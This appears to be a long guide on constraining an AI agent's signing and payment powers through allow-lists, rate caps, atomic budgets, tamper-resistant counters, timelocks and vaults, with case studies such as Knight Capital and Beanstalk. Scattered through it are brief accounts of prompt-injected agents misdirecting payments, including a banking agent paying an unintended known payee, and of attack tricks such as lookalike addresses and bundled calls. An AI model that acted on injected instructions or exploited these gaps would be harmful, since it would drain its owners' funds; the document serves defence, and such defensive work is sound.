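Privy's *Allowlist a specific smart contract*, a sample policy from a wallet company, checks only that a transaction goes to the USDC contract's address, not which operation it calls. A second rule lets the key sign any structured message for the network Base, which could include one that gives a stranger access to tokens. The sample shows customers how to write a rule, but a developer who copied it unchanged would limit the key very little.

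A better rule also specifies the function, recipient and amount. Turnkey's *Ethereum (EVM)* advises customers to upload the contract's interface description so that rules can refer to arguments by name. Rules that locate arguments by their position in the data are easier to get wrong and can break if the contract's encoding changes.

### Token approvals

The "approve" function lets another address, the spender, withdraw tokens later, up to a stated amount. Exchanges use it because their contracts collect the tokens themselves. Applications often request an unlimited amount so the user never has to approve again. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) found that 60% of approval transactions on Ethereum were unlimited, and that 22.4% of users held tokens that a spender could still take.

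A limit on outgoing payments may not catch an approval, so the owner should give approvals their own allow-list entry that fixes the spender and caps the amount at what the purchase needs. The owner should then set any remaining allowance to zero after the purchase. Fireblocks, another wallet company, lets customers write rules for approvals separately from those for transfers and other contract calls.

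The owner can also grant an allowance by signing a message called a permit, which the spender submits later. A verifier that checks only transactions would never receive the permit. The agent should be able to sign such messages only if the owner has listed their type, token, spender and amount.

### Contracts that forward calls

Suppose the company keeps its USDC in a smart-contract wallet that the agent's key controls. Every transaction goes to the wallet's address and calls a function such as "execute", while the real destination is inside the arguments. A list that permits the wallet and "execute" therefore permits everything the wallet can do. The verifier has to decode the inner call and apply the list again, repeat this for every nested call, and refuse the transaction if it can't decode one of them.

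Sometimes the forwarding doesn't appear in the request. Turnkey's Solana rules cover transfers that the transaction makes directly, but not those made by another program it calls. If that program moves all the money, the list of transfers can be empty, and in ordinary logic an empty list satisfies "every transfer goes to a known supplier". The owner should therefore allow-list programs as well as recipients, and leave out any program that can send money to an arbitrary address. A simulation can also show where the money would end up if the transaction ran immediately.

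### Contracts whose code changes

Many contracts are upgradeable. The listed address holds a small program that passes each call to a second contract. An administrator can change which contract receives the calls, so the behaviour of a listed address can change while the address stays the same.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested several checks on a simulated blockchain. An agent proposed a trade with an upgradeable exchange contract, and the attacker replaced the contract's code after the check but before the trade executed. Simulating the trade missed all ten attacks because the old code behaved properly. A static allow-list stopped them only because the contract wasn't on it. An AI judge approved two of five attacks when it saw only the request, and all five when it also saw the clean simulation result.

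An owner can limit the allow-list to contracts that nobody can upgrade, but this would exclude USDC, whose issuer can change its code. Recording a hash of a contract's current code and checking it before each signature detects changes made before signing, but not those made between signing and execution. Ghosh's wallet contract addresses these later changes by cancelling the whole transaction if the final balances fall outside agreed bounds.

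The agent may also be able to change the code at the owner's address. Since EIP-7702, a recent change to Ethereum, an ordinary account's key can sign an authorisation for a contract's code to run at the account's address. Anyone who has the signed authorisation can submit it, and if the code doesn't check who is calling it, anyone can take the money. Turnkey recommends listing the permitted contract, network and serial number. It warns that a key allowed to sign certain unstructured data can also sign these authorisations unnoticed, so an owner who needs to sign such data should use a separate key for it.

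### Bundled calls

Some networks let one transaction contain several calls. In Turnkey's documentation, a sample rule for the Tempo blockchain labelled "Allow calls to approved contract" tests only the first call, so an agent could put a permitted call first and a payment to an attacker second. Another sample is meant to allow token permissions below 100 USDC, but its condition is true if *any* permission in the message is below that limit. A message with one permission for 50 USDC and another for unlimited USDC would pass.

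Every call in a bundle has to pass the list, and the verifier should limit the number of calls and add up their amounts. Otherwise, a bundle of five $1,900 payments would satisfy a rule that allows $2,000 per payment. Turnkey's policy language can require every call to meet a condition and can limit the number of calls, and its documentation includes examples of both.

### Lookalike addresses

An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits, and software often displays only the first and last few. An attacker can keep generating keys until one gives an address that matches the address of a company's supplier at both ends. Matching four digits at each end takes about 16^8 (4.3 billion) attempts on average, or about seven minutes at ten million attempts a second. The attacker then sends the company a tiny payment from the matching address, hoping that someone will later copy that address from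 the transaction history. For many tokens, the attacker can also record a transfer of zero tokens that appears to come from the company.

A verifier compares all 40 digits, so it rejects a lookalike address if the list is correct. In Ghosh's tests, the allow-list stopped every payment to a lookalike, while the AI judge stopped three of five. Someone could still add the wrong address to the list, so whoever adds a supplier should get the address through a channel the agent can't influence and confirm it by phoning a number the company already had.

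### File paths that lead elsewhere

A path can begin in a permitted folder and end outside it. In "orders/2026/../../release/build.sh", each ".." moves up one folder, so the file is in "release". A symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, can do the same without any "..". If "orders/2026/latest" points to the release folder, an agent that writes to "latest" changes the release. A check that compares only the start of the path would also allow "orders/2026-old" when the permitted folder is "orders/2026".

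The verifier should resolve the path to its final location, compare whole folder names, and work from a private copy of the file, as it does with any signing request. For commits, it can examine the files recorded in the commit and refuse symbolic links. The default policy of *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway that checks agents' tool calls from a separate machine, forbids paths to system directories and key files. A deny-list like this also has to use the resolved path, because a link can give a key file a harmless name.

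### What narrow lists cost

Three tests roughly indicate how much legitimate work an allow-list blocks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) had a model write a list of tools for each task before the agent read any outside material, then applied these lists to logs of an older agent. Ghosh used a fixed list for a cryptocurrency wallet. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) let an agent pay only people whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's history.

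| Test | Legitimate work | Successful attacks, without and with the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools chosen for each task | 16.2% of tasks blocked | 45.7% → 9.6% |
| The same, but reading the user's own data is always allowed | 8.8% of tasks blocked | 45.7% → 9.6% |
| Fixed wallet list | 16.7% of scenarios refused | 100% → 28.6% |
| Known payees | Task success fell from 79.2% to 70.8% | 46.5% → 0% |

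Another owner can't use these rates to predict their own results. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defences, and most of the attacks used unknown contracts, which an allow-list handles well. Yu and colleagues used only 16 banking tasks, too few to be sure that task success fell. Shavit's method assumes that a blocked agent gives up. In a small trial, a newer agent ignored all 20 injections without an allow-list.

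Allow-lists block legitimate actions when the lists are incomplete. Shavit's lists omitted a tool that about 15% of the tasks needed. Letting the agent read the user's own data freely roughly halved the number of blocked tasks. It didn't let more attacks through, because almost every attack did its damage by writing or sending something. Ghosh's list blocked a legitimate exchange that nobody had added. The known-payee rule blocked a real bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. *Agent-Sentry* passes cases like this to an AI judge.

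A static allow-list works worst for rare, important actions. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computer networks, such a list blocked all legitimate high-impact changes, while a gate that checked for approval let the approved ones through.

Lists also need upkeep. *Roles Modifier V2 Migration & Updates to Endowment Permissions* describes the fifth version of a list that limits how an outside firm manages money for ENS, the organisation behind a naming system for Ethereum. The firm may sell any of 16 tokens but buy only seven, which makes 105 pairs on each of several exchanges. The update, which ENS members had to vote on, added one exchange, removed outdated services and cancelled old token approvals. Members left the previous list active until a later vote, so it could still allow actions missing from the new one.

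Removing an entry narrows what the agent can do, so more people can safely be allowed to remove entries than to add them. Lido, a service for pooling Ethereum deposits, has separate roles for adding and removing permitted calls. If adding entries is slow, staff will be tempted to write broad ones, such as every function of a contract or every folder in a repository. A log of which entries the agent has used helps the owner find entries that can be removed.

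### Permitted but foolish

All 40 attacks that the fixed list missed in Ghosh's tests used contracts on the list. In some, the agent agreed to buy tokens at any price. The attacker saw the pending order, bought first to push the price up, and sold after the agent had bought at the higher price. The list allowed the exchange, the function and the tokens. A rule could require a minimum number of tokens in return, but choosing the right minimum requires a current market price, which the list doesn't contain.

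In 8 of 288 attacks on the banking agent, the injection couldn't get money to the attacker, but the agent instead paid someone already in the account's history. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that checking whether an account had authorisation is no longer enough, and that every economically important step should stay within the owner's mandate. An allow-list can check only the parts of that mandate that the owner has listed as permitted values. If the purchasing agent orders the same printer toner three times from a known supplier at the usual price, every payment matches the list.

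## Rate caps and the largest possible loss

An allow-list checks each request by itself, so it approves a third order of printer toner as readily as the first. A rate cap limits the number or total value of payments in a given period. It doesn't distinguish good payments from bad ones either, but it lets the owner calculate in advance the most an agent could spend before someone stops it.

### Four kinds of cap

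| Cap | Example | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per signature | No payment above $2,000 | Any number of $2,000 payments |
| Per period | At most $10,000 in 24 hours | Another $10,000 the next day, and every day until someone notices |
| Per session | At most $50 from the start of a task to its end | A new session with a new allowance |
| Lifetime | At most $5,000 with this key, ever | Nothing more, unless the owner raises the cap or issues another key |

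A cap can also limit the number of signatures instead of the amount of money. MetaMask lists frequency limits, which slow bursts of requests, alongside per-transaction and daily limits.

Session caps suit tasks with a clear end. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, announced in February 2026, have both session caps and limits on single transactions. But a session cap does little to limit the total loss if the agent can start new sessions freely. Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away its tokens, began a new session after a crash, which would have reset a session cap to zero.

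The simplest lifetime cap is a separate wallet holding little money. No program has to keep count, because a payment that exceeds the balance fails. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, announced plans for such wallets in summer 2026. The owner keeps money in an Account Wallet and gives each agent a Virtual Wallet with an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper argues that $10 is plenty for an agent to try many services that cost a few cents each. His example for staff is $100 a week each for AI services, with a person able to approve more. Fortune (2026) describes the limits as optional. When Cloudflare announced the wallets, customers could only reserve a name. The Indian payments company Cashfree launched a prepaid wallet for agents on 24 November 2026, and its co-founder says in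 CIOL's *Cashfree Launches Wallet for AI Payments* that agents can spend only what is in it.

A small balance caps lifetime losses only if nothing refills it. If the owner's bank tops the wallet up to $10,000 every night, the balance works as a daily cap. If the bank tops it up whenever the balance runs low, there is no cap. Strangers can also add money, as they did with Lobstar Wilde's wallet, so the owner should regularly move any excess out.

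InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) points out that controls like Cloudflare's set a budget but can't express rules about how payments relate to each other, such as a ban on paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour.

### The most an agent can sign for

Suppose an attacker takes control of the purchasing agent at 11 p.m. on Friday and the company stops it at 5 a.m. on Sunday, 30 hours later. Until then, the attacker sends forged invoices from known suppliers as fast as the cap allows. The most the verifier will sign depends on how it counts "$10,000 in 24 hours".

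A fixed window starts again from zero at set times, such as midnight. The attacker can use the whole cap *C* in every window that the attack touches. If each window lasts *W*, an attack of length *t* can touch *t/W* windows, rounded up, plus one more because it may begin partway through a window:

most signed = C × (⌈t/W⌉ + 1)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "rounded up". Here 30/24 rounds up to 2, and adding 1 gives 3 windows (Friday, Saturday and Sunday), so the verifier can sign for up to $30,000.

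A rolling window looks back over the 24 hours before each request. To find its limit, divide the attack into stretches no longer than *W*. Each stretch can contain at most *C*, so

most signed = C × ⌈t/W⌉

The attacker spends $10,000 at 11 p.m. on Friday and another $10,000 a day later, when the first payments no longer count toward the cap, for a total of $20,000.

A token bucket is an allowance that refills gradually. It holds at most *B*, each payment takes its amount out, and it refills at a steady rate *r* until it is full. An attacker who finds it full can spend that amount and everything that flows in afterwards:

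most signed = B + r × t

If the bucket holds $10,000 and refills at $10,000 a day, or about $417 an hour, 30 hours allow $10,000 + $12,500 = $22,500.

| Length of attack | Fixed window | Rolling window | Token bucket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,007 |
| 30 hours | $30,000 | $20,000 | $22,500 |
| 30 days | $310,000 | $300,000 | $310,000 |

The fixed window does worst in a short attack, because the attacker can spend $10,000 just before midnight and $10,000 just after. The company's rule limits spending "in any 24 hours", so it needs the rolling window. A bucket can meet the same rule if *B* + 24*r* is no more than $10,000, for instance with a $4,000 bucket that refills at $250 an hour. But then the agent can spend at most an average of $6,000 a day over the long run.

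Developers still use fixed windows and buckets because they need less memory than a rolling window. A rolling window requires a record of every payment in the past 24 hours, while a fixed window needs one running total, and a bucket needs its level and the time of the last change. The difference hardly matters for an agent that pays a few dozen invoices a day, but it can matter for one that pays for thousands of web requests.

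The table's last row shows that a daily cap does little against a patient attacker. The company could add a second cap of, say, $40,000 in any 30 days. When several caps apply, the strictest one limits the loss, so a month of forged invoices would cost at most $40,000 instead of $300,000. However, the second cap may also stop legitimate payments in a busy month. An attacker can also use a cap to block payments deliberately. For example, five forged invoices of $1,900 leave only $500 of the day's allowance for real suppliers.

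The $20,000 doesn't include payments that wait 24 hours, because the cap doesn't apply to them. Those payments could still empty the account if nobody cancels them. The time *t* runs until the owner has stopped the agent, which may be long after the first warning.

All three formulas count what the verifier signs, but the money may move later. If the agent receives the signed payments itself, an attacker can save them up for five days and send the bank $50,000 of them in one minute. An expiry time in each payment prevents most of this. If payments expire an hour after signing, any that the bank pays out in a 30-hour period must have been signed in the 31 hours before the period ends, and the most that can be lost under the rolling cap is still $20,000.

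### Coinbase's Agent Controls

Coinbase for Agents lets customers connect an AI agent to their account to trade cryptocurrency, shares and derivatives. On 11 November 2026, as PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports, the company announced Agent Controls, which include three limits:

- a maximum size for each trade
- a maximum volume of trades in 24 hours
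- an automatic stop when the portfolio has lost a set percentage of its value, after which the agent can't trade until the customer switches trading back on

The Paypers explains that the limits run on Coinbase's servers and that customers change them through their own login, which requires a password and two-factor authentication. According to Coinbase's documentation, the agent can read its limits but can't change them. The 24-hour limit is rolling. Setting a limit to zero pauses all the agent's orders, and if the customer sets no limits, there is no cap.

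The spending limits never prevent the agent from cancelling an order or closing a position. This is sensible, because a cap that stopped it closing a position could trap it in a losing trade. Conversions and transfers between the customer's own portfolios don't count towards the limits.

A limit on trading volume is different from a limit on losses. An agent that buys $100 of a coin and immediately sells it for $99 has traded $199 and lost $1. With some derivatives, a trader can lose more than the initial stake. The automatic stop responds to actual losses, but only after they happen. If a customer with a $20,000 portfolio chooses a 5% limit, the agent stops trading once the portfolio is worth less than $19,000. As Coinbase describes it, the stop prevents new trades but doesn't sell what the agent already holds, so the portfolio can keep falling. A general fall in the market could also stop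 an agent that has done nothing wrong.

Payments for data over the x402 protocol have a separate limit of 5 USDC each. The agent can set a lower maximum for one request, but this doesn't limit spending per day or session. Coinbase warns that its servers don't enforce spending limits that customers merely tell the agent to follow. A thousand payments would cost up to 5,000 USDC unless one of the account's other controls stopped them. An attacker would struggle to profit from this, since the payments go only to a selected group of data providers and the agent has no tool for withdrawing money. Coinbase advises customers to create a separate portfolio for the agent and put in only what they are willing to risk.

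### Requests that arrive together

The formulas assume that the verifier's count is always right. The earlier example of two $800 payments showed how two requests can each pass a check against the same total. With more requests, the excess grows. If *n* requests for an amount *a* all pass before the verifier adds any of them to the total, the total can reach

C + (n − 1) × a

If the purchasing agent has already spent $8,000 and sends twenty requests for $2,000 each at once, its total could reach $48,000. Agents often issue several actions at once, and InfoQ notes that Cloudflare has not published how its allowance handles this.

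Handling one request at a time prevents the problem, but it is slow if each request has to wait for an AI judge or a person to decide on the one before. With atomic reservation, the verifier checks the cap and sets the money aside in a single step that nothing can interrupt, and does the slow work afterwards. For the $1,340 invoice, the database command could look like this:

```
update budget
set reserved = reserved + 1340
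where spent + reserved + 1340 <= 10000
```

The database runs such commands on the same record one at a time. If the condition is false, the command changes nothing, and the verifier refuses the request. Otherwise the request continues to the slower checks. If they reject it, the verifier releases the reservation. If they approve it, the verifier moves the amount from "reserved" to "spent", saves the result, and only then requests the signature.

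If the bank hasn't answered after a payment is signed, the verifier must keep the amount reserved, since the payment may have gone through. It should ask again using the same serial number. Coinbase has agents do much the same for x402 payments. The agent creates an identifier before it pays and reuses it if the outcome is unclear, because a new identifier could put a second hold on the customer's money.

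### Separate counters

If a company gives each of its ten agents a separate daily cap of $10,000, it can lose $100,000 in a day. This could easily happen if all ten read the same mailbox and one email contains a prompt injection. An agent that can create more agents or wallets could increase its total allowance without limit, so the cap should apply to the account the money comes from.

The same problem arises if the company runs several copies of the verifier for reliability and each keeps its own total. The copies can share one counter, but then none can sign when the counter is unavailable. Or the company can divide the cap, giving each of four copies a $2,500 limit. The copies then don't have to communicate, but one may refuse a payment while the other three are still under their limits.

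### Prices and refunds

If an agent pays in anything but dollars, a cap in dollars depends on a price. If the price source reports a tenth of the true price, the agent can send ten times as much as the owner intended. An attacker may be able to cause this for a token that few people trade by selling enough of it to push the price down for a few minutes.

Coinbase estimates an order's value when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so an order to buy at the market price can cost more than the estimate. The agent can avoid this by stating the exact amount to spend. If a limit applies and Coinbase can't value the order, it refuses it, which is safer than treating its value as zero.

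An owner can avoid relying on prices by capping the number of tokens. Lobstar Wilde's intended gift was about 35,000 tokens by its operator's valuation, so a cap of 100,000 tokens per gift would have allowed that gift and stopped the transfer of 52 million.

Refunds can weaken a daily cap if the verifier subtracts them from the day's total. An attacker who controls a supplier's account could receive $2,000 and send back a refund that the bank will reverse two days later. The refund restores the agent's allowance, so the attacker can repeat this all day. Genuine refunds can also let the agent exceed the cap. If the company returns $5,000 worth of goods it bought last month, the agent can spend $15,000 today instead of $10,000. The simplest rule is to count only outgoing money and have a person restore the allowance after a large refund.

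Cancelled payments can also let an agent exceed the cap. A signed blockchain transaction usually remains usable until another transaction uses its serial number. If the verifier restores the budget as soon as the agent reports a cancellation, the agent can spend that budget again and still submit the old transaction.

### A count that goes backwards

A verifier can detect that its payment history is missing and stop. A restored copy of yesterday's backup is harder to detect, because the history is there and looks correct. Encrypting or signing the records doesn't help, since the old records still decrypt and their signatures are still valid.

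A counter that can't run backwards solves this, provided that restoring a backup doesn't restore the counter as well. A TPM chip can hold one. The verifier uses it as follows:

1. Before each signature, it raises the chip's counter by one, for example from 4,162 to 4,163.
2. It saves the new total together with the number 4,163.
3. It asks for the signature.
4. Whenever it restarts, it compares the number in its records with the chip. If the records say 4,100 and the chip says 4,163, it refuses to sign.

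A crash between the first two steps also leaves the numbers different. A person then has to find out what happened, but the crash doesn't let the agent overspend.

With a rolling 24-hour cap, the company can also recover by refusing all automatic payments for 24 hours and then starting the count from zero, because by then every earlier payment has dropped out of the window. This works only if no other copy of the verifier was signing in the meantime. It doesn't work for a lifetime cap, where old payments count forever. Like any cap per period, it also relies on a correct clock. If an intruder can set the verifier's clock forward by a day, the agent gets a new allowance.

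### How Ethereum validators keep count

Ethereum's validators already use signing records of this kind. Each validator puts down a deposit and signs blocks and votes on blocks. If it signs two conflicting blocks or votes, the network takes part of the deposit and expels the validator, which is called slashing. Ethereum divides time into numbered slots, and a validator must not sign two different blocks for the same slot, so in effect it has a cap of one block per slot.

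The program that signs for the validator therefore records what it has signed. Sproul, Saint-Leger and Ryan (2020) proposed a common file format in *EIP-3076* so that operators can move this record along with the key when they switch programs. The record can be complete, or it can contain only the latest messages. If the latest block was for slot 243, a signer with the shorter record will sign a block for slot 244 and store that number, but it will refuse a new block for slot 243 or any earlier slot. It may sometimes refuse a harmless block, but it only has to remember one number for blocks.

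The format's rules for moving records address the backup problem. Operators should export the record only after the signer has stopped, because an earlier copy would miss anything signed afterward. When a signer imports a record, it keeps the higher of its own slot number and the imported one. If the file ends at slot 243 and the signer has already reached 351, the signer stays at 351.

Sproul and colleagues also describe a program whose clock runs a day ahead, so that it casts votes for periods that haven't happened yet. If the operator then switches to a second program without moving the record, the validator risks casting conflicting votes throughout the next day. Such clock errors have occurred in practice.

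Consensys' *Slashing protection*, the documentation for a program that signs with validator keys, warns that the program's record gives no protection if several nodes use the same key. Kiln, a company that runs validators, says the main cause of accidental slashing is two programs using the same key. This typically happens when a backup system comes online while the main one is still running. Some operators instead send all signing requests for a key through a single signer. Containment Chamber's *Anti-Slashing Protection* describes a signer that checks a database before every signature. Several copies of this signer can share the database.

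A payment verifier can use the rule about slots almost unchanged, by rejecting any serial number that isn't higher than the last. A lifetime total also only rises, so if two backups from the same verifier differ, it should use the higher total. A rolling daily cap requires more than one number, because the verifier has to track when each payment drops out of the 24-hour window.

### Knight Capital

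A correct count doesn't limit losses unless it can stop the next request. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million after its software ran out of control for 45 minutes, even though the account where many of the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit. Knight accepted the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order on the incident without admitting or denying its findings.

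According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's automated router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to the market. An old part of the router's code had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using that code in 2003, moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the old code. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. On the eighth server, that setting still switched on the old code, which now kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

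The router sent millions of orders to fill 212 customer orders, and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router. Purchases and short sales together left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which grew by an average of $2 million every 0.8 seconds.

Nothing connected the account's $2 million limit to the router. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, and people had to watch it because it sent no automatic alerts. It also didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions building up but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old code on them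 too. The firm's automatic stop for losses covered only certain strategies of one trading group.

A rule the SEC had adopted in 2010, Rule 15c3-5, already required brokers to have controls that act before an order reaches the market. These must be reasonably designed to block

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that exceed limits on price or size, singly or over a short period, or that appear to be duplicates

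The rule also requires the financial limits to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, even when a customer's own software sends the orders. Traders therefore can't control the limits on their own orders, just as an agent shouldn't control its own cap. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those coming in. Checking payments against the orders staff have recorded would likewise catch a second payment for the same toner, even if the day's total was far below the cap.

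### When one signature does all the damage

A cap on payments works because a payment's amount usually limits the loss it can cause, and the amounts can be added up. Many other signatures have no amount that limits the loss. Suppose an agent signs updates for a program with 100,000 users and may sign one release a week. If an attacker gets a back door into one release, the updaters will install it on every machine that accepts the signature. A second malicious release would add little damage. Reducing the cap to one release a month would give the attacker fewer attempts, but a single malicious release could still reach all of those machines.

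At DigiNotar, the false certificate for Google's domains was enough by itself to expose users' traffic, so a cap of one certificate a day would not have prevented it.

Some signatures, such as token approvals, move no money when the agent signs them, so a cap that counts only transfers doesn't limit them. The verifier should count an approval for 500 USDC as 500 USDC spent and refuse unlimited approvals. Signing a message that adds a new owner to a wallet can give away everything in it, and there is no sensible amount to count against the cap. A small payment can also commit the company to spending much more, for example if paying $12 for a first month starts a three-year contract.

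For such signatures, the owner has to control what the agent signs, because limiting how often it signs won't help. One good way to do this for a software release is to register the hash of a reviewed file in advance.

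## Mandatory delays, human approval and who may change the rules

The purchasing company's daily cap doesn't cover payments that wait 24 hours, so a bad one goes through unless someone notices and cancels it in time. The company could instead require a person to approve each of these payments, so that a payment doesn't go through if nobody responds. Neither control helps if the agent can change the rule that imposes it.

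### How a delay works

Suppose the agent asks to pay $48,000 to an account that isn't on the company's list.

1. **Request.** The verifier stores the exact payment and the earliest time at which it may sign, 24 hours later.
2. **Notice.** It sends the payee and the amount, as parsed from the payment itself, to everyone who can cancel.
3. **Waiting period.** No signature exists yet. If the verifier signed at once and left the agent to hold the payment back, the agent could send it to the bank immediately.
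4. **Cancellation or execution.** If someone cancels, the verifier deletes the request. Otherwise it checks the stored payment against the current rules once more, since the company may have paused the agent in the meantime, and signs.

The notice can be private or public. A private notice goes to a few people and has to arrive somewhere the agent can't interfere with it, because an agent that sorts the company's mail, for example, could archive the notice before anyone reads it. A public notice, such as one on a blockchain, lets anyone raise the alarm, including a monitoring service the owner has hired, but it also shows competitors what the owner is about to buy.

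### Timelock contracts

On a blockchain, a smart contract can hold the money and impose the wait itself. Such a contract is called a timelock. In simplified form it has three functions:

```
schedule(action):            only for proposers
    ready_at[hash(action)] = now + 24 hours
    publish action

cancel(id):                  only for cancellers
    delete ready_at[id]

execute(action):
    id = hash(action)
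    refuse unless ready_at[id] exists
    refuse if now < ready_at[id]
    refuse if now > ready_at[id] + 7 days
    delete ready_at[id]
    run action
```

The contract recomputes the hash before it runs anything, so nobody can replace the published action with another during the wait. Deleting the entry prevents the action from running twice. The seven-day limit stops an attacker from collecting actions that nobody cancelled and running them all months later.

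Someone who steals the signing key can bypass a delay enforced by the verifier, but someone who steals a timelock proposer's key still has to wait out the timelock's delay.

Maker, a lending system on Ethereum, adopted such a delay after a warning. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) reports that researchers told Maker on 7 February 2020 that an attacker could take over its voting system. On 18 February, they told Maker that borrowed money made this easier. Three days later, Maker announced a 24-hour delay on decisions made by vote.

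### Bitcoin vaults

*Bitcoin Covenants* (Möser, Eyal and Sirer, 2016) proposed a similar protection for Bitcoin, whose scripts can do much less than a smart contract. Its vault has a vault key for ordinary spending and a recovery key that the owner keeps offline.

1. The owner sends coins to the vault.
2. To withdraw them, someone uses the vault key to publish a transaction that starts the wait. In the paper's example this lasts 100 blocks, or about 17 hours.
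3. If nobody intervenes, the coins can then go anywhere.
4. During the wait, the owner can use the recovery key to move the coins to another output with the same rules, which cancels the withdrawal.

A thief who steals both keys can keep starting withdrawals, but the owner can cancel each one. The thief can keep the owner from getting the money but can't get it either, so the only way to profit is to offer to stop in return for a share. Making that offer means contacting the victim, which gives the police a lead. Hacking Distributed's *How to Implement Secure Bitcoin Vaults* (2016) argues that vaults would therefore discourage theft.

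The design needs an instruction that Bitcoin doesn't have. Lillian Wang, in *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults*, finds that the most practical method under today's rules is to sign the withdrawal and the recovery in advance and then delete the key that signed them. Nobody can then sign a different transaction, so the coins can move only through the prepared transactions. But nobody can prove that the owner deleted the key, and an owner who loses the prepared withdrawal may lose the money. The amount also has to be fixed from the start, which would be a poor fit for an agent whose payments vary.

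Developers have proposed several new Bitcoin instructions. *BIP 345* described one for vaults, with software on the owner's phone that watches the blockchain for unexpected movements of the coins and lets the owner move them to safety. Its supporters withdrew it in favour of BIP 443, a more general proposal that lets the owner choose the amount and destination at the start of each withdrawal.

A delayed withdrawal is easier to monitor if the transaction that starts the wait names the final destination. A monitoring service can then compare the destination with a list of the owner's usual addresses and raise the alarm within minutes. In some designs, that transaction doesn't contain the destination, and Lillian Wang points out that a theft then looks exactly like a normal withdrawal until the money has gone.

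### How long a delay has to be

A delay works only if

time to notice + time to cancel < delay

Suppose this total time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 hours. The chance that it exceeds a delay of *D* hours is then e^(−D/6). For a 24-hour delay this is e^(−4), or about 1.8%, so roughly one bad payment in 55 would get through.

| Delay | Average reaction 6 hours | Average reaction 3 hours | Average 6 hours, but nobody reads 5% of notices |
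| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 36.8% | 13.5% | 39.9% |
| 12 hours | 13.5% | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| 24 hours | 1.8% | 0.03% | 6.7% |
| 48 hours | 0.03% | less than 0.001% | 5.0% |

Halving the reaction time helps exactly as much as doubling the delay, without holding up legitimate payments. In the last column, a longer delay soon stops helping, because waiting longer makes no difference if nobody reads the notice. Sending each notice to two people who check independently would help more.

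The exponential distribution also doesn't account for weekends. If the company's office is closed from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday, a 24-hour delay that starts between Friday evening and 8 a.m. on Sunday ends before anyone returns. This window lasts 38 hours, or 23% of the week, and an attacker can choose to strike then. The company could pay someone to be on call or pause the delay while the office is closed. It could also use a 72-hour delay, which includes at least ten working hours over an ordinary weekend but not over a long one.

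### Beanstalk

In April 2022 an attacker waited out a 24-hour delay and robbed Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project whose depositors voted on changes. A successful proposal could run code that moved the project's money. An emergency procedure let a proposal take effect after that delay if it had two-thirds of the voting power behind it.

Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* describes two proposals that the attacker submitted the day before the theft. One would transfer the project's funds to the attacker, and the other would send $250,000 in tokens to Ukraine's official donation address. On 17 April, once the wait was over, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which is taken out and repaid within one transaction. Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, say the loan bought about 80% of the voting power. In the same transaction, the attacker voted,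 ran the emergency procedure, emptied the funds and repaid the loan. The survey *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

The theft supports the claim that a delay protects only if someone is watching, but watching might not have been enough. According to Wango and colleagues, the proposal pointed to a contract that the attacker hadn't yet put on the blockchain, so reviewers had no code to read. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) gives a different account, in which the attacker presented the malicious proposal as a donation to Ukraine and used a standard for upgradeable contracts to hide its real effect. A reviewer who had the power to cancel requests, and a rule to cancel any whose effect nobody can determine, could still have stopped the theft.

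The wait was also in the wrong place. It ran before the vote, when the proposal had little support and a reviewer could reasonably have ignored it. No wait followed the vote, so the attacker could pass the proposal and carry it out in the same instant. A delay should begin only after the last step that an attacker controls. The purchasing agent's 24-hour delay should therefore restart if the agent changes anything in the request.

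### What a delay costs

A delay holds up every payment it covers, and nearly all of them are legitimate. Suppose the company expects one attack in ten years, aimed at a $100,000 payment. With an average reaction time of 6 hours, a 24-hour delay would prevent 98.2% of the expected loss, which is worth about $9,800 a year. If 500 payments a year have to wait, the delay pays for itself as long as each wait costs the company less than about $20. That is plausible for ordinary invoices, but not for a spare part that a factory can't run without or a software update that closes a hole attackers are already using.

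Owners want a fast route for emergencies, but attackers can use it too. Beanstalk's attacker used the emergency procedure, and fraudsters often mark forged invoices as urgent. It is safer to prepare for likely emergencies, for example by putting a repair firm on the allow-list with its own cap before anything breaks. For other emergencies, the company can let two people jointly end a delay early after they have phoned the supplier.

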